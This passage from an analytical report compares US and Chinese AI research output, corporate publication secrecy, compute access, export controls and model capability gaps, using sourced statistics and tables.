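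Europe is a second, less discussed case, in which a long and substantial lead in papers was not followed by a lead in models. By Hung's figures, the 27 countries of today's European Union had more AI papers than the United States in 2000, and about 50 percent more in 2010 and 2015 (a 23 percent share against 15 or 16 percent). The United States was slightly ahead in 2020. Ten to fifteen years after Europe's widest leads, the EU countries on HAI's chart had one notable model between them, from France. This evidence is imperfect, because the EU's research money and companies are spread across many countries.

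These data also don't support the reverse explanation, that building successful models raises a country's share of AI papers. America's share fell from 18.5 percent in 2020 to 12 percent in 2025, while its companies dominated language models.

There are not yet enough years of data for a proper statistical test of whether paper leads come before model leads. Hung tested only whether past values of one country's share of papers help to predict another's, and warned that 26 annual observations gave the test little power. Epoch AI's capability index covers far fewer years.

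China would take the lead in models around 2031 if that lead follows its lead in total papers by 25 years, or around 2034 if it follows parity in the top 5 percent of papers by 15 years. Nothing in the record so far rules out either delay. If the 100 most cited papers are what matter, the delay may not have started yet.

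## Who writes the papers, who builds the models, and what stays unpublished?

Universities write most AI papers, while companies build nearly all the notable models. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1 percent of the AI papers of 2024 to academia and 11.5 percent to industry. In the February version of its model list for 2025, companies working alone made 87 of the 95 notable models (91.6 percent), and academia working alone made one.

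Five more were joint projects between companies and universities, which probably explains why Tsinghua University has four models on the list and the University of Illinois has three. Few organisations both publish papers and build models on a large scale. Google is the main exception, with a long record of highly cited papers and 191 notable models from 2014 to 2025, more than twice as many as any other organisation.

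### Who publishes in China and the United States

| Sector's share of AI papers, 2024 | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 68.1% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| Industry | 11.5% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Government | 12.4% | 25.1% | 12–13% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4.6% | 2.2% | 12–13% |

Companies write 24.5 percent of America's AI papers and 18.0 percent of China's. But China publishes 17.8 percent of the world's AI papers and America only 7.3 percent, so Chinese companies still published about 1.8 times as many papers as American companies. Chinese companies also make fewer notable models, so the mismatch between papers and models isn't just a result of Chinese research happening in universities and American research in companies.

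The largest difference is in government institutions, which published about five times as many papers in China as in the United States. The Chinese institutions probably include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with more than a hundred institutes. ETO found that the academy produced nearly 20,000 AI articles from 2017 to 2022, more than any other organisation in the world.

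By this calculation, universities account for about 57 percent of China's lead in papers, government institutions for about 34 percent and companies for about 13 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because American non-profits publish more than Chinese ones, which narrows China's lead. Excluding government institutions in both countries, China still has 2.1 times as many papers as the United States, compared with 2.4 times when they are included.

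These splits are safer for comparing the two countries than for comparing either with the world. Academia's share is between 50 and 56 percent in China, the United States and Europe, which together have about 59 percent of the papers with a known country. For the world figure to be 68 percent, academia would have to write about 88 percent of the papers everywhere else. That is believable for India but less so for Japan and South Korea, so Stanford HAI may have treated joint papers differently when calculating the regional and world shares.

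A laboratory can also be in a different country from its owner. According to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba wrote the most papers with universities at leading AI conferences, and six of the ten most active companies were in China. Microsoft Research Asia is based in Beijing, so its work adds to China's paper count even though its American owner can use that work first.

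### How many papers are about large general-purpose models?

Only about 8 percent of each country's AI papers are about large language models, the technology behind today's frontier models. This share is based on ETO's counts of language model papers and of all AI papers.

| English-language papers, 2019–2024 | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 459,932 | 261,681 | 1.8 |
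| Papers on large language models | 37,377 | 19,925 | 1.9 |
| Language models as a share of all AI papers | 8.1% | 7.6% | 1.1 |
| Citations per AI paper | 22.3 | 33.9 | 0.7 |
| Citations per language model paper | 37.3 | 80.3 | 0.5 |

China's lead in papers is slightly larger in language models than in AI as a whole, so a focus on other kinds of AI doesn't explain the mismatch.

China does less well on citations. American language model research has about 1.6 million citations and Chinese research about 1.4 million, calculated by multiplying papers by citations per paper. Across all AI, China leads by about 10.3 million to 8.9 million. Some of the American lead in language models arises because the average Chinese paper is newer and has had less time to collect citations. China's annual output of language model papers grew by 691 percent from 2019 to 2024, while America's grew by 288 percent.

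The United States also leads at the more selective venues. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences. Using titles and abstracts, a small language model classified 16,193 of them as being about large language models. The United States ranked first and China second throughout 2019 to 2024. The model will have misclassified some papers, but probably without favouring one country.

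Most language model papers are not about how to build a better frontier model. Xia and colleagues found that natural language conferences concentrate on adapting and evaluating models, although they also cover training and reasoning. Work at the main human-computer interaction conference is largely about prompting and ethics. Software engineering is similar. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Petke and Sarro, 2026) examined 1,918 papers from the field's leading conference. China, the United States or both appeared in 74 percent of the papers from 2023 to 2026 that used language models. Much of this work applies models that somebody else trained.

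The broader category "generative AI" gives a higher figure than 8 percent. Stanford HAI gave that label to about 34,000 papers in 2024, or 13 percent of the world total, compared with 46 percent for computer vision. The 22.4 percent often quoted for computer vision is its share of all topic labels, and one paper can have several.

China and the United States specialise in different areas of AI. ETO's data for 2017 to 2022 show that China concentrated more on robotics and computer vision, and the United States more on AI safety and slightly more on language. Xia and colleagues likewise found that China emphasised models that combine images and text. Poleg, using OpenAlex data for 2021 to 2025, found China ahead in most of the largest applied topics.

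Medicine is an exception to the idea that Chinese researchers work on applications and American researchers on the core technology. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, about a tenth of English-language AI papers have a medical application. Of these, 21 percent have authors in the United States and 15 percent have authors in China. Combining these figures with each country's share of all AI papers implies that roughly 15 percent of American AI papers are medical, compared with 6 percent of Chinese ones.

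ETO's figures cover only English-language papers, and ETO advises particular care with the figures for China. Counting Chinese-language papers would raise China's totals, but there is no good evidence on whether it would raise or lower the share of China's papers that are about language models.

### Why universities produce so many papers

For a university researcher, the paper is usually the finished product. Hiring and promotion committees, grant agencies and doctoral programmes need a way to compare people whose work they can't fully judge, and publications are easy to count. A researcher who divides a project into three papers may do better than one who spends the same time on a single difficult result. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model anyway.

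Chinese universities once rewarded publishing unusually directly, by paying researchers for individual papers. In *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Quan, Chen and Shu collected the bonus policies of 100 Chinese universities and found payments ranging from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper, with the highest sums for *Nature* and *Science*. Many universities also paid for ordinary papers in indexed journals. In 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying for papers and to judge researchers on a few representative works instead of their total number of papers.

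The bonuses probably helped China's count grow, but they can't explain why its share of AI papers kept rising after the policy changed. Universities may have been slow to follow the new rules, and promotion in China, as elsewhere, still depends on publications. More researchers and more research funding probably matter too.

### Why companies publish, and why they stop

A company publishes research when it benefits more from publishing than from keeping the work secret. Papers help it recruit, because scientists want a public record they can take to their next job. They also build its reputation among customers and investors, and encourage outsiders to test a method, improve it and write software around it, which can make the company's approach the standard.

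Recruitment used to give companies a strong reason to publish. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, technology companies spent a decade attracting academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Google published its transformer paper during this period, in 2017. Sharing the design did Google little harm at the time, since nobody was selling a chatbot based on it. OpenAI then used it for its GPT models.

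ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave companies more reason to keep their methods secret. A method that made a model better or cheaper could win customers from a rival within months. Such a method also becomes more valuable as a company spends more on training, while the recruiting value of a paper about it stays about the same. Semafor reported that by February 2024, leading companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

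In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted generative AI papers from five American companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They found signs of a general decline between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep one at Google DeepMind.

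Strauss and colleagues suggest that the decline also happened because DeepMind had turned from a research laboratory into the developer of a product, Gemini. If researchers spend their time on the next release, some results never become papers even when nobody forbids it. Paper counts leave out these results too, but loosening the publication rules wouldn't get many of them published.

In June 2026, The Information reported that frontier companies were still moving toward publishing less, and that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, was encouraging academics to publish more open research in response.

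### How far have companies withdrawn?

Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the 100 most cited AI papers for 2022 and only six for 2024. But Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a move towards joint work.

Universities have also been catching up in language model research. Xia and colleagues found that Google ranked first or second by number of papers every year from 2019 to 2023, but that universities such as Tsinghua, Zhejiang and Nanyang in Singapore led by 2024. A company can fall in such a ranking without publishing less. Companies remain active in more applied areas. Williams and colleagues found industry authors on 23.4 percent of language model papers in the main research track of the software engineering conference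 from 2023 to 2026, compared with 16.9 percent of the track's other papers.

Companies seem to be keeping selected work secret rather than retreating from publishing in general. They still publish about safety, evaluation, applications and many smaller technical questions, but they are much less willing than before to explain how they train their best models.

Some of that knowledge still spreads when researchers change employers. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 to found a chatbot company. He returned in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal and moved to OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Information. Researchers who change employers can't legally take confidential documents with them, but they still know which approaches failed. The main frontier companies are close together in California, so these moves probably help them more than they help developers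 in China.

### What Chinese companies disclose

Developers can decide separately whether to release a model's weights (its trained parameters), its training code, its data, and a description of how it was made. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and only four had fully open-source training code. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had none. The most common form of access in 2025 was a paid interface, available for 45 of the models.

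The leading Chinese companies have disclosed much more about their methods than their American rivals have. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI explicitly withheld the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model said that it had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The report also gave the chip-hours used and explained how DeepSeek trained the model with low-precision arithmetic and kept the chips from waiting for one another. DeepSeek's paper on R1, its first widely used reasoning model, described how to train a model to reason by rewarding correct answers. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025.

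Moonshot and Alibaba did much the same in 2025. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, described a modified optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 covered a family of models, the 36 trillion tokens used to train them and the stages of training. A competent laboratory could learn a good deal from any of these reports, whereas the GPT-4 report disclosed almost nothing about training.

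Even so, the Chinese reports leave out a lot, especially about where their training data came from. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) covers a study that scored AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the set of companies partly changed. The companies the researchers considered opaque included DeepSeek and Alibaba.

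Openness also suits a company that is trying to catch up. Such a company has fewer secrets that the leader would want, and free weights attract foreign users who might not trust, or be allowed to use, a service hosted in China. As the company gets closer to the frontier or finds more paying customers, it has less reason to give its best work away.

Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, in September 2025 and those of the reasoning version in January 2026, while continuing to release smaller models. ByteDance has long kept its main Doubao models closed. If more Chinese companies do the same, their published research may come to understate their abilities, as it already does for American companies.

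### Could unpublished papers erase China's lead?

In 2024, China published roughly 27,000 more AI papers than the United States, a lead equal to 10.5 percent of the total of about 258,000. If the papers with no known country are split between countries in the same proportions as the rest, the lead was about 44,000. One way to judge whether secret American research could close this gap is to estimate how much each researcher at a frontier laboratory would have to be withholding.

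The number of researchers is uncertain. In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time employees and that Google DeepMind still had far more. Many of those people don't do research. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not be counted as AI staff, and Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found recent growth in technical roles that help clients use AI. Ten thousand researchers across all the American frontier laboratories in 2024 is therefore probably a generous guess.

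| Researchers | Unpublished papers each, to erase a lead of 27,000 | To erase a lead of 44,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 20,000 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

An average of 2.7 is less plausible than it sounds because it counts each paper once, however many authors it has. If a typical paper has five authors, the average researcher would need to be an author of 13 or 14 unpublished papers a year, on top of the published ones.

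These companies' published output makes such a hidden stock even less likely. The five companies in Strauss and colleagues' data took part in 2,157 generative AI papers in five and a quarter years, or about 410 a year. To build up that stock, they would have to withhold about 66 papers for each one they published. This ratio is somewhat overstated because it leaves out their papers on other kinds of AI.

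American companies together published about 4,600 AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's figures. To erase China's lead, they would need to have nearly six unpublished papers for each published one, even if Chinese companies withheld nothing. Correcting for papers with no known country doesn't change that six-to-one figure. If, more realistically, American companies withheld one paper for each one they published, China would still have twice as many papers as the United States. If Chinese companies did the same, China would have 2.3 times as many, compared with 2.4 times when only published papers are counted.

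Secrecy therefore has little effect on the number of papers, but it could greatly affect their importance, because company papers attract far more attention than most.

| Generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
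| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six American universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so these totals are lower than the 2,157 above. The five companies wrote 30 percent of the papers and received 60 percent of the citations. Some of those citations come from people who only used a company's model, and companies may choose to publish work that will attract attention. But an embargo on "strategic" papers is meant to hold back the results most useful to competitors, so the missing papers are unlikely to be the least important.

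Databases also miss some important research that companies do publish. OpenAlex, the source of Stanford HAI's paper counts, contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues used it, because it omits work that appears only on a company's website. They also found that their data lacked OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which was a direct forerunner of ChatGPT and has about 13,000 citations. Adding the missing papers would barely change the American paper count, but the OpenAI paper alone has more citations than all the Anthropic work in the table.

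A dozen papers can change a list of 100 even though they barely affect a total of 258,000. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of American papers in the top 100 fell by 18, while the number of industry papers fell by 11, from 17 to six. If the lost industry papers were all American, companies publishing less could account for up to 11 of those 18 places. Chinese companies' detailed reports can still make the list, while comparable American work often remains unpublished. China could therefore take the lead in highly cited papers without overtaking the United States in the research that matters most for frontier models.

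## How much of the mismatch does access to compute explain?

A developer can publish an idea for any number of others to use and still use it itself, but it can't train models on its chips while others are using them. For example, after DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, any laboratory in California could use the method, and DeepSeek could keep using it too.

The case for compute is that published ideas reach all serious developers quickly, so they improve every country's models and hardly affect which country is ahead. On this view, a lasting lead has to come from inputs that don't spread, mainly chips, data centres and the money to pay for them. A country could then write most of the world's AI papers and still trail, because foreign developers with more chips would get more out of its ideas than its own developers would.

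Skilled people move between countries less easily than ideas but more easily than data centres. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang argues that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because American laboratories offer them more compute. Even a method doesn't spread while a company keeps it secret.

### What developers use compute for

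Researchers need compute long before the final training run. They train many smaller models to test changes to the design, the data and the training method, and most of those changes do not help. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas, and can test them on models closer to full size. A shortage of chips therefore slows research as well as training, even in a country with many researchers.

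After releasing a model, a developer needs compute to answer users' requests. Reasoning models need more compute per request because they work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip that first shipped in 2022. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve roughly a billion users.

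### Training compute by model

Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train each model, and labels each estimate with a confidence level. The table also gives each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
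| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 141.6 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 125.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 139.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 145.3 |
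| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2024 | 3.4 | Confident | 136.5 |

Grok 4 used about 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, if the speculative figure is right. That ratio compares the largest model with the smallest. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later, and only about four times as much as Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI has no estimate for several of the strongest American models of late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

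Training compute is a poor guide to how these models rank, and one very large training run evidently isn't enough to produce the best model. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Grok 3 used 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored only two points higher than the March 2025 version of V3, a difference within the margin of error.

### How much compute each country has

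Wang puts American compute at roughly seven times China's and says the gap is widening. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies the same ratio. It reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Wang may have relied on Epoch AI's data, so the two figures may not be independent.

Other estimates differ mainly in how they treat smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes both and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, or about 14 percent.

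| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

If the United States could use all the rest, its advantage would be about six to one. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, puts the US share at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one.

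The Chinese figures are less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's median is lower. One possible sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

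National totals also don't show how much compute each developer has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably goes to work outside frontier labs. Still, OpenAI alone has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 60 percent of ChinaTalk's total for all of China. The two countries' largest single sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

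### Money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one. Stanford HAI cautions that the Chinese total leaves out government guidance funds, state-initiated investment funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, though the amount was probably higher in recent years. If the funds had invested $25 billion in 2025, the United States would still have been ahead by more than seven to one.

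The figures also exclude what large companies such as Alibaba and Google spend out of their own revenue. Including that spending would be unlikely to favour China. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing and infrastructure, almost as much as all private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025.

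Across the eleven countries in Hung's data, private investment tracks the number of notable models more closely than paper counts do. The rank correlation between investment and notable models in 2025 is 0.66, compared with 0.32 for papers. Without the United States and China, the correlations are 0.35 for investment and −0.27 for papers. Spain isn't among the fifteen countries on Stanford HAI's investment chart, so it ranks last here. With so few countries, the difference could be chance, and investors also favour companies that already have good models. South Korea is the main exception, with eight notable models and only $1.8 billion of investment.

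### US export controls since 2022

The US government restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and sales to particular companies such as Huawei, before it restricted AI chips in general. Since October 2022 it has restricted chip sales to China based on the chips' technical performance, and Nvidia has responded by making weaker versions for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk estimates what Chinese customers bought in each period.

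| Period | Best Nvidia chips China could buy legally | Bought, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800, with slower links between chips | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed | 224,000 |

The H800 was nearly as fast as the H100 at arithmetic, so the first export controls did little to limit training. The H20 was far slower at arithmetic, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models for users.

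The United States both tightened and loosened its chip export rules in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2026 it began to consider exports to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, case by case. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), exporters must show that the sales don't reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

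Part of China's shortage of compute is its own government's choice. The US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to make its companies less dependent on American technology. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting the Chinese government's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so the chips in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute.

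The US government has meanwhile targeted Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe guidance from May 2026 under which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports a rule of 16 November 2026 on rented chips. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips are China's largest source of compute, so this rule could matter more than any change to direct sales.

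### China's own chips

Chinese chips now make up more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominates frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

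Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Much of its chip production so far has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease after that, but American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines from Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

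Software is a further handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Developers can still train large models on Chinese chips. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

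Large exports of H200 chips would help China far more than Huawei currently can. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Suppose that the United States has k times as much compute as China, and that effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows g-fold a year in both countries. China reaches today's American level once its effective compute has grown k-fold, which takes

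lag in months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

A realistic value of g combines growth in compute with progress in methods. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki that cites Epoch AI, says that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. That halving is a gain of 2^(12/8) = 2.8 times a year. Multiplying 2.8 by 4.25 gives g = 12.

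That may be too fast for the years ahead. According to Epoch AI, the total compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, g is 7. If methods also improve more slowly, so that the compute needed halves only once a year, g falls to 5.

| Lag in months | g = 5 | g = 7 | g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| k = 7 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| k = 14 | 20 | 16 | 13 |

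The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- A model's capability depends only on the effective compute behind it.
- Both countries get better methods at the same time.
- Both put the same share of their compute into their best model.
- An H100-equivalent is equally useful whether it is an Nvidia chip in Texas, a smuggled one or a Huawei one.
- k and g stay constant.

Secrecy violates the assumption about methods, but its effect is modest. If American companies kept every improvement to themselves for six months, their methods would stay about 1.7 times as efficient as China's. With g = 12, that adds two and a half months to the lag. If k keeps rising, as Wang expects, China will also need longer to catch up than the table shows.

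How each country divides its chips could matter more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that OpenAI has only 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It describes a scenario in which China pools two thirds of its 15 percent share in one national effort. That effort would have at least as much compute as OpenAI, and the ratio between the two countries' totals would no longer be a good guide to the lag.

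With k = 7 and g = 12, the formula gives a lag of nine months, the top of Wang's estimate of six to nine months for the actual lag. The slower growth rates give longer lags, so compute is more than enough to account for the American lead. Epoch AI puts the average lag for 2023 to 2025 at seven months, which would mean either that Chinese developers got about 1.6 times as much out of each chip as American ones or that k was closer to 4 in those years. The second explanation is plausible because China's share of the world's compute has been falling.

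### The American lead before the controls

The United States was ahead before export controls could have had much effect. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's best chips. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, weeks after the first general controls.

Chinese companies didn't lack chips at that point. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the usual training format. At a third of that speed, 20,000 of them could have done all the training for GPT-4 in about four months. Chinese companies together had about ten times that many, though any single company may not have had 20,000 to spare.

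Money can't explain the whole mismatch, though defenders of the compute explanation can argue that Chinese developers lacked it. American AI companies raised about $471 billion in private investment from 2013 to 2024, roughly four times the $119 billion that Chinese companies raised. Adding the $184 billion from state funds to the Chinese total would reduce the ratio to about 1.6 to one.

A better explanation is that American companies bet on scale earlier. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably with more compute, data and parameters. Chinese researchers could read the paper the same day, but few companies anywhere were willing to spend heavily because of it. This fits the view that a published idea gives no country a lasting advantage. It also means the early American lead came from how companies chose to use their chips and money,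 not from access to chips. Export controls can help explain only why China has found it hard to catch up since.

### Strong Chinese models with little compute

The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Chinese models should be further behind if compute largely determines how good a model is.

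These figures cover only the training of the released model, not failed experiments or the chips that serve users. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report. That is less than 2 percent of the H800s that China bought legally. Chinese companies also have older chips from before the controls, and they rent newer ones abroad.

Later models also need less compute because methods improve everywhere. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of its training compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, any competent developer could have matched GPT-4 by then with about a sixth of its compute. V3 did better than match GPT-4, as its March 2025 version scored 11 points higher, but most of the saving came from ordinary progress. A follower can also save compute by avoiding approaches that have already failed for others,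 and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

American laboratories can build efficient models too, and can apply Chinese methods to far more chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used almost the same amount of compute as Qwen3-235B Thinking, which came out two weeks earlier. The Chinese model scored nearly six points higher, so Alibaba seems to have used its compute more efficiently in this case. But the comparison isn't even, because OpenAI designed its model to be cheap to run.

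Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest constraint in building it. Yan also said that a redesign had made the model 55 times as efficient as it had been two months earlier. A shortage can push developers to find such savings, but it still limits what they can build.

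### Notable models per chip

China has about a seventh of America's compute but made 59 notable models for every 100 American ones in 2025. That is about four times as many models per unit of compute, but the United States made about four times as many per paper. A forecast based only on papers would therefore predict about four times as many Chinese models as there were, and one based only on compute would predict about a quarter as many.

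Compute predicts which country has the best model better than it predicts how many notable models a country makes. Training a notable model can cost as little as a few million dollars and use a small fraction of China's compute, so having seven times as many chips doesn't produce seven times as many notable models. At the frontier, developers compete to be first, and the country with more compute can try more ideas and train larger models sooner. That fits the record from 2023 to 2025, when China made dozens of notable models but none that led Epoch AI's index.

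## Has the capability gap closed since China's open-weight reasoning models?

In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones ranged from a few weeks to about nine months. Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Chinese models come closest when people vote on answers or when developers choose which benchmarks to report. They trail furthest on long, difficult tasks, especially ones whose questions aren't public.

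### Votes between two answers

Arena is a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford HAI relied on these ratings when it concluded in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

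| Comparison on Arena | Date | Difference in points | Stronger model's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | February 2025 | 5 | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | March 2026 | 39 | 55.6% |
| GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, then the best open-weight model | May 2023 | 174 | 73.1% |

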